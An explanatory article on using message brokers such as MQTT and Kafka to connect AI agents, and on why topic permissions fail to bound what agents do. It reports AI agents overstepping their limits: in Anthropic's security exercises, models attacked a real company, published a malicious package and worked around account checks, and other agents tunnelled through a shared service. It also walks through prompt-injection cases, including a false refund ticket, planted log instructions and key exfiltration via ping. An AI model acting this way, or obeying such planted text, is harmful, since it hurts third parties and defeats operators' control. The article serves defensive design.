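# Publish-subscribe brokers and tool permissions for AI agents: what messaging middleware can and cannot guarantee

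## How publish-subscribe messaging works, and how AI agents came to use it

In publish-subscribe messaging, a program addresses each message to a named channel, called a topic, rather than to a recipient. Publishers send messages, and subscribers register to receive whatever arrives under a topic. One program can be both. An intermediary program, the broker, receives the published messages and delivers them to the subscribers. The technique dates from the 1980s, and financial services, video streaming and networks of household and industrial devices all use it. Developers now also use it to pass work between AI agents, which are language models that read text and call other programs.

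Using a broker to connect AI agents raises a security problem. A broker can enforce rules about which program may publish or subscribe to which topic, and designers of agent systems often rely on those rules to limit what each agent can do. Engineers developed such rules for subscribers whose code they could read in advance. An agent's behaviour comes from training, and it may act on text in a message that nobody at the receiving end meant it to obey. Only some of the limits that worked for ordinary programs still hold for agents.

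### One message, from publication to delivery

Messaging products use different terms for the same things. *Message-Oriented Middleware Systems* (Al-Manasrah, AlSader and colleagues, 2026) compared ten open-source systems and found that a "topic", as most of them call it, is a "subject" in one, a "stream" in another and a "channel" in a third. MQTT was the most widely supported standard, available in five of the ten. It began in 1999 as a protocol for monitoring oil pipelines over expensive satellite links, and later spread to sensors, lamps and factory machines. Its current definition is OASIS's *MQTT Version 5.0* (2019). MQTT's terms are the most useful to know here because most of the agent systems described below run on it.

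Suppose an online shop has a complaint form on its website and a program in the back office that sorts the complaints. The sorting program starts first. It connects to the broker over the network and sends a subscribe request containing a topic filter, an expression that specifies which topics it should receive. The broker records the filter, which here is `shop/tickets/new`. When a customer submits the form, the form's program connects to the same broker and publishes a message with a topic name, `shop/tickets/new`, and a payload, which is the customer's text. The broker compares the topic name with every recorded filter, level by level and character by character (`Shop/tickets/new` would not match), and sends the message to each client whose filter matches. If the accounts department has subscribed to the same topic, it also gets a copy.

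MQTT lets the publisher choose among three delivery levels. With "at most once", a message may get lost, and with "at least once", it may arrive twice. OASIS suggests the third level, "exactly once", for billing, since a duplicate there could mean a wrong charge. These levels apply only to transport. The standard describes MQTT as "agnostic to the content of the payload", so the broker forwards a demand for money the same way it forwards a temperature reading.

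A subscriber can use wildcards to match many topics with one filter. Slashes divide a topic name into levels. The plus sign matches exactly one level, so `shop/orders/+` matches `shop/orders/1042` but not `shop/orders/1042/address`. The number sign matches any number of levels and must come last, so `shop/orders/#` matches both of those names, `shop/orders` itself, and every topic later created under it. A client that subscribes to `#` alone receives every message on the broker except those on topics that begin with a dollar sign, which brokers commonly reserve for their own status information.

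A broker can also store messages for future subscribers. If a publisher sets the retain flag, the broker keeps that message as the topic's retained message, replacing any earlier one, and by default sends it to each new subscriber whose filter matches the topic. This suits information that rarely changes, such as an order's status. However, a program that subscribes to `shop/orders/#` may immediately receive the last retained message for every order, including orders from months ago, unless the messages have expired or a publisher has cleared them.

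Several clients can share one subscription. The broker then sends each message to only one of them, which lets identical copies of a program divide the work.

### The agent loop and prompt injection

A tool-using agent is a language model run in a loop. The surrounding software first assembles the context, which is the text the model will read. It includes the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, any newly arrived message, and a description of each available tool. The model then produces either a plain answer or a tool call, which consists of a tool's name with its arguments filled in, such as "refund, order 1042, $180". The software runs the named tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again, until the model answers without calling a tool. The model only produces text, so the software must carry out any action, such as moving money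 or switching on a lamp. Many systems connect the model to its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for describing tools to a model and passing its calls on to them.

A model receives everything in its context as text, regardless of who wrote it. Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input that leads the agent to follow instructions its operator did not give. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), attributes the weakness to the technology itself, which "inherently does not distinguish" between instructions and data. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which deceives people with plausible lies.

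### How agents and brokers came together

In *Towards Message Brokers for Generative AI*, Saleh, Pirttikangas and colleagues (2023) expected generative AI to follow the same path as the Internet of Things, the network of connected sensors and appliances. Brokers had become the standard means of communication there because they could handle large numbers of devices and let different kinds of devices exchange data. Saleh and colleagues thought a similar transition for AI "may be inevitable" for reasons of throughput, interoperability and quality of service.

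Some agents use a broker that was already in place for other devices. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT*, describe a home-automation system in daily use, with three agents running on a desktop computer, a phone and a small gateway machine, each using a model from a different company. The lamps, switches and sensors in such homes commonly communicate over MQTT, so the agents do too. Each agent has an inbox topic, and another topic mirrors all messages so that a person can follow them in a chat app. Every decision, device command and status report passes through one broker. Zhan and colleagues point out that a protocol designed for telemetry now carries commands between autonomous agents that control physical equipment.

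Engineers at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich chose MQTT for the simulated factory described in *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, 2026). The factory has six modules around a conveyor belt, including two for assembly and one for quality inspection. Each module has its own agent, and each agent has its own tool server exposing what that module can do, such as inserting a block or inspecting a plate. In one arrangement, a central agent publishes a task to a module's command topic. The module's agent goes through the loop described above until it has a plain-text answer, which it publishes to its reply topic. In another arrangement, there is no central agent, and each module's agent has an extra tool, `send_message`, that publishes to the topic of a named neighbour.

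In the second arrangement, the software inserts a neighbour's message into the model's context as a user turn, where a person's request would normally go, with a short prefix naming the sender. To the receiving model, a message from the bus therefore looks much like an instruction from its user.

In the simulated factory, agents that messaged one another without a coordinator solved 93% of runs on average, over nine production tasks with ten runs each. A single agent holding every tool also solved 93%, in less than half the time, while the arrangement with a central agent solved 87%. The central agent did best on one hard case, in which a conveyor segment reported success without moving anything. It found a workaround in all ten runs, while the agents without a coordinator did so in five and the single agent in four. These results come from one plant and one mid-sized open model, but they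 give no sign that splitting work over a broker makes agents more capable in general. The advantages that Köhle and colleagues cite for MQTT are practical ones, namely that new agents can join without changes to the existing ones and that one message can go to many receivers.

Other designs send the tool calls themselves over the broker. Solace's *How Agent Mesh Manages Workloads* describes a commercial product, Solace Agent Mesh, that has three groups of processes. Entrypoints take in requests from a web page or a chat service, executors run the agents' loops, and a separate tool runtime runs scripts. The groups communicate only through topics on the broker. When a model requests a script, the executor publishes an invocation message, a worker subscribed to the matching topic starts the script as a separate process, and the result comes back over the broker. Requests to agents also go through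 the broker. According to Solace's *The Event-Driven Mesh*, each agent has a named queue, and the broker delivers each request to exactly one running copy of that agent.

But the broker does not carry every tool call. Built-in tools run inside the executor's own process, and the executor contacts MCP servers and ordinary web services directly. An operator who watched only the broker would see requests between agents and calls to the sandboxed scripts, but not these other calls.

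Wactorz, an open-source system, goes furthest in relying on topics to connect agents. Its agents never address one another by name (Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues, 2026, *Wactorz*). A user types a request, such as turning on a lamp when the laptop's camera detects a person, and a language model writes the Python code for one agent that publishes detections and another that switches the lamp. For every topic, the system records which agents publish to it, which read it and an example of a real message. When the user later asks for a count of the people detected, the model receives this record before it writes the new agent, so the code reads the field that the detector actually sends. The user doesn't have to mention the detector, and no one has to change it.

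Most Wactorz agents are thus programs that a model wrote, and between repairs their code can be read like any other program's. If an agent keeps raising errors, the system sends its code and the error report back to the model, which rewrites the agent while everything else continues to run. Kasnesis and colleagues say that such a repair "restores liveness, not intent". In their demonstration, a user had asked for a counter that would divide by zero on reaching ten. The repaired counter kept counting but no longer did the division the user had asked for.

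These systems use wildcards mostly for oversight. In EdgeCitadel (*Poster: EdgeCitadel*, 2026), agents communicate through a single broker, and a monitoring program subscribes to all agent, task and system topics. The program stores every message in a database, feeds a dashboard, and publishes the commands that people issue from the dashboard. Anyone who took over this program could read all the traffic and issue commands.

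At least one research design does not use fixed topic names. In *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026), an agent's subscription corresponds to its system prompt, and a broker routes each message based on its content. The wording of a message can therefore influence who receives it, which cannot happen in MQTT because it matches topic names character by character. According to the paper, this basic protocol does not guard against misbehaving participants.

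### The refund example

In the shop example from the beginning of this section, we can now replace the sorting program with agents. The example is small enough to check by hand.

| Component | Reads | May publish to | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web form | what customers type | `shop/tickets/new` | none |
| Triage agent | `shop/tickets/new` | `shop/refunds/requests` | none |
| Refund agent | `shop/refunds/requests` and `shop/orders/#` | `shop/replies/out` | pays refunds of up to $200 |

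Customers see whatever appears on `shop/replies/out`. The wildcard gives the refund agent all the shop's orders, because any complaint might concern any order.

A customer submits a ticket through the form, saying that a parcel came damaged and that a supervisor has already approved a refund of $180. No supervisor has done so. The triage agent, which turns complaints into requests, publishes "refund $180, approved by supervisor". The refund agent receives this message from another agent, on the topic where genuine requests arrive, with the approval stated as a fact. The order exists and the sum is below the cap, so if the refund agent calls its tool, the shop pays.

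No component exceeded its permissions. The form is open to the public, the triage agent may publish requests, and the refund agent may pay up to $200. The ticket contains no code and no command to ignore earlier instructions, so a filter that looks for these would let it through. It is a plausible lie of the kind OpenAI describes, and the triage agent restates it in the shop's own format before it reaches the refund agent.

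Someone could also use a ticket to seek information, for example by asking the shop to confirm the delivery address for someone else's order. The refund agent has that address through its subscription, and it writes to a topic that customers see. The $200 cap would not prevent the disclosure, since no money moves, and neither would removing the refund tool.

For every agent on a broker, someone has to decide what it may read, including anything other agents pass on to it, and what it may trigger, including anything other agents do because of a message it sent.

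## Decoupling in space, time and synchronisation

Engineers often justify a broker by saying that it decouples programs, so that none depends directly on another. The usual definitions come from *The Many Faces of Publish/Subscribe* (Eugster, Felber and colleagues, 2003), which divides decoupling into three properties. Space decoupling means that publishers need no references to subscribers and no record of how many there are, and the same holds for subscribers with respect to publishers. Time decoupling means that the two do not need to be active at the same time, so a message can reach a subscriber after the publisher has disconnected. Synchronisation decoupling means that publishing does not block the publisher, and that a subscriber can receive a notification while busy with something else.

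A remote procedure call, in which one program calls a function on another machine and waits for the result, gives the caller none of these properties. If the shop's web form called a refund program this way, it would need that program's address, fail whenever the program was down, and do nothing else until an answer came. Eugster and colleagues compared eight styles of communication, and only publish-subscribe fully provided all three kinds of decoupling.

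A decoupled publisher can still influence a subscriber, as an example in the same paper shows. A trading program subscribes to stock quotes and buys whenever the company is Telco and the price is below 100. Anyone who can publish a quote of 90 for Telco can make the program buy, without knowing that the program exists, being online when it acts or waiting for the outcome. The definitions of decoupling cover who must know whom, who must be running and who must wait, but not what a message may cause. One line of code determines how the trading program responds to a quote, but nobody can work out an agent's response by reading its code in the same way.

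### Space: who is asking and who will act

Space decoupling makes parts replaceable. The shop can swap the refund agent for a human clerk, or add a fraud checker that reads the same requests, without reconfiguring the triage agent.

As a result, the refund agent does not know who is making a request. When "refund $180, approved by supervisor" arrives on `shop/refunds/requests`, the agent can tell from the topic only that some program with access to it published the message. This would matter little to a program that refunds every damaged parcel under $200. But the agent's decision depends on whether a supervisor really approved the payment, and the delivery mechanism gives it no way to check.

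The publisher also has no information about who will act on its messages. Suppose the shop first used the requests topic to feed a list that a clerk read each morning. The triage agent could then write loosely because the clerk would check every line. If someone later subscribes an agent with a payment tool, that agent can move money in response to the same loose sentence, although nothing has changed at the publisher. *Uncovering the Hidden Potential of Event-Driven Architecture* (2023) lists difficulty controlling who sees data as a drawback of decoupling producers from consumers. When agents subscribe, it also becomes harder to control who acts on the data.

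### Time: old messages and new readers

Time decoupling lets a system survive outages. If the refund agent goes down overnight, the form can keep accepting tickets. An MQTT broker can keep a disconnected client's subscriptions and buffer messages until it reconnects, as *LLM-Assisted Model-Based Fuzzing of Protocol Implementations* (2025) describes. Eugster and colleagues note that a subscriber may process a message hours after it was published, and that neither the publisher nor the subscriber controls when.

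The same storage preserves hostile text. Suppose the shop publishes each order's status as a retained message that includes the customer's delivery note. In March a customer writes in the note that management has approved full refunds for late parcels. The only subscriber at the time prints address labels, so the sentence does no harm. In June the shop deploys the refund agent, which immediately receives the retained message through its wildcard subscription. The customer did not need to know that an agent would read the note. Testing the agent on newly written messages before launch would not have revealed the problem. A durable log such as Kafka, a widely used streaming system, increases the risk because it stores whole sequences of messages rather than only the latest one per topic, and a new reader can start from an old position.

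Hostile text planted in a cloud log can stay there until an agent reads it. For *LogJack*, Shah (2026) planted 32 such texts in real Amazon cloud resources, including error logs, incident reports and build output, and asked agents to debug the affected systems. Planting the text requires no special access, because applications commonly log the user input that caused an error. The texts resembled ordinary repair notes, such as an error message followed by a command that would "restore service permissions" according to a nonexistent numbered procedure. Shah tested eight models, with five trials per text. The share of trials in which a model's first dangerous command matched the planted one ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86.2% for Llama 3.3 70B, with GPT-4o at 52.5%. When Shah added an instruction not to execute any fixes, the share was below 2% for every model except Llama, which remained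 at 30%.

The tests took place in April 2026, so they don't cover current models. The test software also offered tools that accepted any command, and Shah treats the results as an upper bound for agents with narrower tools. The results show that an agent can treat a stored record as an instruction long after someone wrote it, and some models do so even when the record is harmless. Shah's ten harmless controls included reports of incidents that staff had already resolved, with the steps they had taken. Llama issued dangerous commands in 22 of 50 trials on the controls.

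A genuine message can also do damage if it reaches the wrong task. In *TRAP*, Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) delivered unaltered tool results from one task to another through a recovery store, a queue or a cache. In their opening example, one task looks up the status of order 1837 while another is meant to cancel order 2941. The software delivers the status result to the cancellation task, and the agent cancels order 1837. Across eight models, three agent frameworks and seven kinds of work, 65% of trials ended with a wrong change to the stored data. Claude Opus 5 made such errors in 2% of trials and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 97%, while the choice of framework made almost no difference.

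The experiment forced the misdelivery, so it does not show how often real systems make this mistake. But Zhi and colleagues cite a published vulnerability in an MCP software kit that could send correct responses to the wrong client. An attacker can also replay messages, as Zhan and colleagues found in the home-automation system. When Zhi and colleagues used checks outside the model to confirm that a result was still valid for the current task, the errors disappeared in the settings they tested.

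If an ordinary event-driven program loses its state, an operator can often restore that state by feeding the stored messages to a fresh copy. This only works if the program always responds to the same messages in the same way, which an AI agent may not do. A second copy of the refund agent, given last week's tickets, may approve a refund that the first copy refused. It may also pay a refund that the first copy has already paid. MQTT's "exactly once" level does not prevent this second payment, because it does not cover a stored message that someone publishes again.

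*LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026), a design from Meta, deals with this problem by writing every model output, as well as the inputs, to a durable log. A restarted agent reads the recorded outputs instead of calling the model again, so the replay of its conversation is exact. Actions on the outside world need different treatment, because running them again could duplicate them. After a crash, the software reports the interruption to the model, which proposes steps to find out how far the interrupted action had got. These steps go through the same safety checks as any other action. An investigator who wants to know why an agent paid a refund also needs the recorded outputs, because replaying the incoming messages alone may produce a different decision, with different reasons.

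### Synchronisation: no caller waits

Publishers do not wait for subscribers, so a slow subscriber does not hold up the rest of the system. This matters for agents, which may need several model calls to handle one message. The shop's form can accept hundreds of tickets while the refund agent works through the first, and the shop can start more copies of the agent if the queue grows.

In a direct call, the caller receives a result or an error, and its code can compare the result with the request or stop waiting after a timeout. By the time the refund agent pays the $180, the triage agent has moved on to other tickets and no component is waiting for the outcome, so none can detect that the payment was wrong or stop it. A waiting caller might miss the mistake too. The web form, for example, would probably treat "refund paid" as a success. But a direct call gives programmers a place to add a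 check, which a bare publication lacks.

LogAct adds such a point to a message-driven agent. The model's proposed action is logged as an intention. Separate programs, called voters, vote on it, and another program uses their votes to commit or abort the action. The executor carries out the action only after a commit. Balakrishnan and colleagues tested an older model on AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt injection attacks. Without voters, 48.2% of the attacks succeeded. A voter that applied fixed rules reduced this to 1.4%, and the remaining attacks involved no action. The rules also blocked some legitimate work. A second voter, itself a language model, restored most of it but increased the time per task by 82%. The result somewhat overstates how well the rules work, because the researchers derived them from the same model's behaviour on the benchmark. The design deliberately gives up some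 of the speed of asynchronous messaging, because the executor has to wait for a decision.

When no caller is waiting, two agents that answer every message they receive can also keep replying to each other indefinitely. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, call the general failure an infinite agentic loop, meaning a feedback path that keeps triggering model calls, tools or other agents without an effective stopping condition. They searched the source code of 6,549 agent repositories for such paths with a program that reported 74 cases, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. That is under 1% of the repositories, although the search finds only loops that are visible in the code. Most agent frameworks offer a limit on the number of turns, but Hou and colleagues found that developers leave it out, set it so that it has no effect, or attach it to something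 other than the path that repeats.

Two agents that exchange messages through a broker could loop indefinitely even if each has a correctly set limit of three turns per run. Each incoming message starts a new run of the receiving agent, which resets its turn count to zero. If different teams wrote the agents, neither team's code contains the whole loop, so an analysis of one project at a time would miss it. A counter in the message itself could limit the whole loop, provided that the surrounding software, not the model, increments it and rejects messages whose count exceeds a maximum.

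Loops of this kind have occurred outside software analysis. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to provoke failures in live agents that had email, chat and their own machines. One researcher got two agents to relay each other's messages, despite having no authority over either. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments by which providers meter model use. The duration matters more here than the token count, which is small. A second apparent loop continued only because a person kept it going.

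*The Webhook Your Agent Sent That Another Team's Agent Received*, a post on the engineer's blog tianpan.co, describes a more damaging case, though it names no company and provides no records. In its account, a support agent published an event called `ticket.resolved` to a shared bus, and a marketing agent for another product line subscribed to the same name. The marketing agent emailed the wrong customer with congratulations and a discount on a product the customer did not own. The loop ran 43 times before anyone noticed.

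### Agreement on what a message means

In that story, the support team used `ticket.resolved` for payment problems and the other team used it for returned goods. Decoupled programs still have to agree on what their messages mean. Hasan and Curry (2014), in *Approximate Semantic Matching of Events for the Internet of Things*, call this dependency semantic coupling and divide it into agreement on event types, attributes and values. If a city's sensors publish "parking space occupied", a program with a rule for "garage spot occupied" will not react to those messages, although the two phrases mean nearly the same. Hasan and Curry proposed reducing the need for exact agreement by matching terms according to how often they occur in the same Wikipedia articles.

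Language models loosen this agreement much further. An agent can understand either phrase without a rule for it, which is a large part of its appeal when systems from different makers need to work together. But the strict agreement also limited what a message could cause a program to do. The program with one rule about parking spaces could do nothing with a sentence about refunds, whereas an agent may well act on it.

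Engineers commonly write the agreed format down as a schema, a machine-readable list of the fields a message must contain, and have software reject any message that does not conform. A schema for the shop's refund requests might look like this:

| Field | Rule | False request |
|---|---|---|
| `order` | number of an existing order | 1042 |
| `amount` | number, at most 200 | 180 |
| `reason` | text, at most 500 characters | parcel damaged, approved by supervisor |

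Every field of the false request passes the schema check. The schema restricts what the order number and the amount can bring about, since an amount of 180 cannot cause a payment of 5,000 if the payment program uses that field. It restricts only the type and length of the reason. No rule about form can determine whether that sentence describes a broken vase or persuades the agent to pay, because the difference lies in its effect on the reader. The shop could replace the text with a choice among "damaged", "late" and "missing". This would leave no room for instructions, but it would remove the detail that the shop wanted a language model to read, and a customer could still choose "damaged" falsely.

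*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which describes agents that investigate break-ins, distinguishes the fields in each log record by their source. Some, such as the time of a request, come from the cloud provider. Others repeat what the client sent, so a provider that records them faithfully passes an attacker's words to every program that reads the log. The paper proposes keeping the two groups apart, and shortening, escaping and clearly delimiting the client's text before it reaches the model. The prototype separates the groups at only one step. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that attackers used crafted requests to plant misleading telemetry (the measurements and logs that systems emit about themselves), which led operations agents to compromise their own server clusters. Cleaning the telemetry according to its structure blocked these attacks without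 harming normal work.

That success may not carry over to the shop. In telemetry, a cleaning program can shorten or drop most text from outsiders because the agent rarely needs it, but a customer's complaint is almost entirely such text. Programs that scan text for hostile instructions did poorly even on logs. In Shah's tests, Microsoft's scanner detected one of the 32 planted texts and Google's detected none, although both detected the same texts once Shah removed the surrounding log format.

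### Containing crashes and disconnecting agents

Decoupling does limit some kinds of damage. If the refund agent crashes, the form and the triage agent keep running and the requests wait. Selvam (2026), in *5 Capabilities Your Broker Needs for Agentic Workloads*, observes that brokers have for decades handled retries, backpressure (slowing senders down when receivers fall behind) and dead-lettering (setting aside messages that repeatedly fail), while agent frameworks now rebuild these functions inside single processes. Selvam adds that today's brokers were not designed for consumers that are non-deterministic and expensive to run. For example, dead-lettering catches a malformed ticket that crashes the agent three times and puts it in a separate queue for a person to inspect. It does not catch a ticket whose text manipulates the agent into making a payment, because the broker counts that ticket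 as processed.

A misbehaving agent is also easier to disconnect. An operator can withdraw the refund agent's access at the broker without editing any program that sends it work, and a clerk can take over the same topic. With direct calls, someone would have to find and change every caller. Stored messages help with the investigation afterwards. EdgeCitadel moved from a plain MQTT relay to a system that keeps durable streams, and *Poster* lists auditable traces among the gains. The operator must still separately revoke any tool credentials that the agent uses without going through the broker, such as access to the payment service. The hostile ticket may also still be in the queue, in which case the clerk will receive it too.

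### AgileLog: giving each agent its own copy of the log

*AgileLog* (Bhat, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts the shared log, the ordered and durable sequence of records underneath systems like Kafka, to suit agents. The log can fork, creating a child copy on which an agent works while ordinary programs stay on the main log.

A severed fork, the ordinary kind, receives no new records from the main log after it is created. That suits a question about last month's sales but not an agent that follows live data, so AgileLog adds the continuous fork. New records on the main log keep appearing in it, in the correct order among the agent's own records, while readers of the main log cannot see the agent's records. A validator (a person, a reviewing agent or a test copy of the program that will consume the records) can inspect the result. The system then either promotes the fork to become the main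 log, if the result is acceptable, or deletes it.

Bolt, the researchers' implementation, creates a fork without copying any data. The fork starts as an index that points to its parent's records in cloud storage. Creating one takes about 50 microseconds, regardless of the log's length, whereas a variant that copied the index needed 100 milliseconds for 25 million entries. Separate brokers serve the forks so that agents do not slow down other work. In a test, an agent looked for anomalies in a million sensor readings while a time-critical program read new data from the same stream. On Kafka, the agent's queries made the program's average delay 14 times as high, and the slowest 1% of deliveries took 130 times as long, compared with periods when the agent was waiting for its model. On Bolt, the agent caused no measurable delay. Much of that benefit comes from the cloud storage rather than from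 forking, since a version of Kafka with similar storage also protected other programs from the effects of heavy reading in a separate test.

In a further test, a supply-chain agent added restocking orders to a stream that another program consumed, and the researchers inserted a formatting error into one order. The error crashed the consumer on Kafka. On Bolt, a test copy of the consumer ran on the fork first, and the faulty order never reached the main log. However, while a fork awaits a decision, readers of the main log cannot go past the point where the fork began, so the consumer's throughput repeatedly dipped and recovered. An agent that opened such a fork and then hung would block the readers indefinitely. Bolt can therefore give each fork a time limit, 500 milliseconds in the experiment, after which it deletes the fork and the readers continue.

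A schema check could also have caught the inserted error, because it was an error of form. Trying the consumer on a fork can in principle reveal errors that a schema check would miss, such as a well-formed restocking order that is absurd given the current stock. This works best when the consumer is an ordinary program. If it is another agent, it may behave well on the fork but differently on the promoted log.

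A continuous fork protects the main log from the agent, but it passes every new record on the main log to the agent, including hostile ones. If the refund agent worked on a fork, it would still receive the false ticket. Deleting the fork afterwards would remove the agent's messages but not reverse the $180 payment.

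## The assumption that a subscriber's behaviour is fixed

A broker's topic permissions, its rules about who may publish or subscribe to what, govern only delivery. Relying on them to limit actions, such as who gets a refund, takes an argument with three premises, which designers seldom write out:

1. The broker delivers to a subscriber only the messages that its permissions allow.
2. A reviewer can read the subscriber's code and list every action that any message could cause.
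3. The code changes only through a release that someone reviews.

If all three hold, granting a subscription grants a known set of actions, and that set stays the same until the next review. The argument works for a fixed subscriber, meaning one whose code determines its response to every possible message and can be read in advance.

When an AI agent replaces the program, the first premise still holds because the broker applies the same rules to both, but the other two become a problem. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from Google, Nvidia and several universities, finds the same assumption throughout conventional computer security, where a policy governs "a static piece of code". An Android app, for example, does a fixed set of tasks, so its developer can choose the permissions it needs and show them to the user at installation. An agent's task depends on what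 the user asks, and it can change while the agent is working.

### Listing what a program can do

Suppose the shop used an ordinary program instead of the refund agent. Ten lines of Python would be enough:

```python
def on_message(msg):
    order = orders.get(msg["order"])
    if order is None or order.refunded:
        return
    if msg["reason"] not in ("damaged", "late", "missing"):
        return
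    amount = min(order.price, 200)
    payments.refund(order.customer, amount)
    order.refunded = True
    publish("shop/replies/out", "Refund sent")
```

A message can affect this program in very few ways. The program stops if the order does not exist or already has a refund, or if the reason is not one of the three accepted words. It stops with an error if a field is missing. Otherwise it pays the customer who placed the order, records the refund and publishes a fixed reply.

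The reviewer can also calculate the most the program could pay out. If the shop has *n* unrefunded orders, at prices *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, no sequence of messages can make the program pay more than min(*p*₁, 200) + … + min(*p*ₙ, 200). For 500 orders at $60 each, that is $30,000. This assumes that only one copy of the program runs at a time. Two copies could both check an order before either recorded the refund, and pay twice, but a careful reviewer would find that in the code too.

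The list doesn't guarantee that each refund is deserved, but it ensures that no message can make the program pay someone other than the buyer. A message also can't make the program publish another customer's address, because the reply is always the same two words.

Mathematically, the program is a function *f* from messages to actions. If *M* is the set of all messages the broker may deliver, the subscription permits at most the actions in {*f*(*m*) : *m* in *M*}. *M* is enormous, but the reviewer does not have to check each message because the code sorts them all into a few cases.

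An agent is a learned policy, so developers can test its response to a new message but cannot determine it by reading the code. The code around the model is readable, but it runs whatever tool calls the model produces. The only complete list of possible actions a reviewer can write is therefore every call the tools would accept, in any order and any number.

| | Ten-line program | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
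| Recipient of the money | the buyer | anyone the payment tool can pay |
| Amount of each payment | the order's price, up to $200 | any amount up to $200 |
| Payments per order | one | as many as the tool accepts |
| Text that customers see | "Refund sent" | any text, including addresses from `shop/orders/#` |

The agent's system prompt may contain the same rules as the program, such as one refund per order and no addresses in replies. These instructions make the agent less likely to break the rules, but the model reads them as text alongside the ticket, whereas the computer runs the program's conditions as tests. As tianpan.co points out, the response to an event then depends partly on a string that the publisher controls.

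Even a list of tools may not show everything an agent can do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The agent asked for a person's approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but not before running `ping`, which tests whether another machine is reachable. Instructions hidden in a code file led the agent to read secret keys and then ping an address that contained them. When the computer looked up that address on the internet, it sent the keys to the attacker's server.

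### Obeying, misreading and overstepping

An agent whose tools permit many actions might still perform only the intended ones. In documented cases, agents have taken unintended actions for quite different reasons.

The best-known reason is that the agent obeys text from an outsider. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model the company trained to attack other models. One target was an agent managing a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red first practised on a simulated copy, where it could see which tools the agent called, and then used the attack on the live machine. The agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered a new item worth over $100 to sell at that price, and cancelled another customer's order. Setting prices, ordering stock and cancelling orders are ordinary work for such an agent, so a review of its tools would have found nothing odd.

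An agent can also misread harmless text written for another purpose. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) calls this unintentional prompt injection, because the effect resembles an attack although nobody is attacking. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a serious misreading. Anthropic was testing its Claude models on capture-the-flag exercises, which require a model to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden information. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In one exercise, the fictional company had the same name as a real website's domain. When Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the simulated target, it found the real company online and attacked it. Over four runs, it extracted credentials and got into a database with several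 hundred rows of real data.

The real company's website contained no instructions for the model. A matching name was enough to lead the model to attack it, much as a shared event name was enough in the `ticket.resolved` story. In all four runs, the model noticed that the system was real but did not stop the attack. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

In the third kind of failure, the agent understands its task but goes beyond it. In another of these exercises, Claude Mythos 5 read that employees of a fictional company would install a Python package that did not yet exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software comes. It needed an email address to open an account, so it searched for a phone number to register one, looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number, and eventually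 found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen outside machines installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that scan new software. One leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that firm's database.

Nobody had injected any text in these incidents. In its first report, in July 2026, Anthropic treated them as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew much of that judgement and disclosed a fourth incident in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It now attributed the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from the incident one at a time, the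 copies judged that 79% of them came from real systems. During the incident itself, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion about 1% of the time.

In one follow-up experiment, Anthropic's researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points just before harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of the replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when one of its own turns came in between, and in 40% when three did. An agent working through a long queue reads its system prompt at the start and much else afterwards, so it may follow a rule less reliably on the fiftieth ticket than on the first. However, the experiment covered only one model and a far more aggressive task than processing tickets.

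These incidents are weak evidence of how often a refund agent would overstep. The exercises told the models to attack something, the usual safeguards were off, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. Newer models also did better. In a simulated version of the scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The incidents do show that an agent can do things nobody asked for without receiving a hostile message, so screening messages cannot restore the reviewer's list.

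Network access lists can fail in a similar way. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses a separate incident at OpenAI, in which administrators had given agents in isolated test environments access to a shared service only so that they could download software packages. The service allowed other uses too, and the agents sent requests through it to the wider internet and to one another. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

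### When the model changes but the code does not

The original argument also assumes that behaviour changes only when someone releases new code. An agent's behaviour can also change when the provider updates the model. If the shop requests the model by a general name, the provider can switch that name to a newer version without notice.

Model versions differ greatly in how well they resist attacks. One type of attack that OpenAI discovered, which imitates the model's own reasoning, succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, tested successive Gemini models on 100 scenarios, with up to 150 attempts at each. Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted every attempt in 3% of the scenarios, 3.7 Flash in 31%, 3.8 Flash in 34% and Gemini 4 Argon in 87%.

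All these changes were improvements, but a newer version is not necessarily better against every attacker. When Kurakin and colleagues used a weaker attacking model, 3.8 Flash resisted attack in 77% of scenarios and its predecessor in 82%, though the gap could be due to chance. An update may also change behaviour that no security test measures. A new version might pay a vaguely worded claim that the old one would have passed to a clerk.

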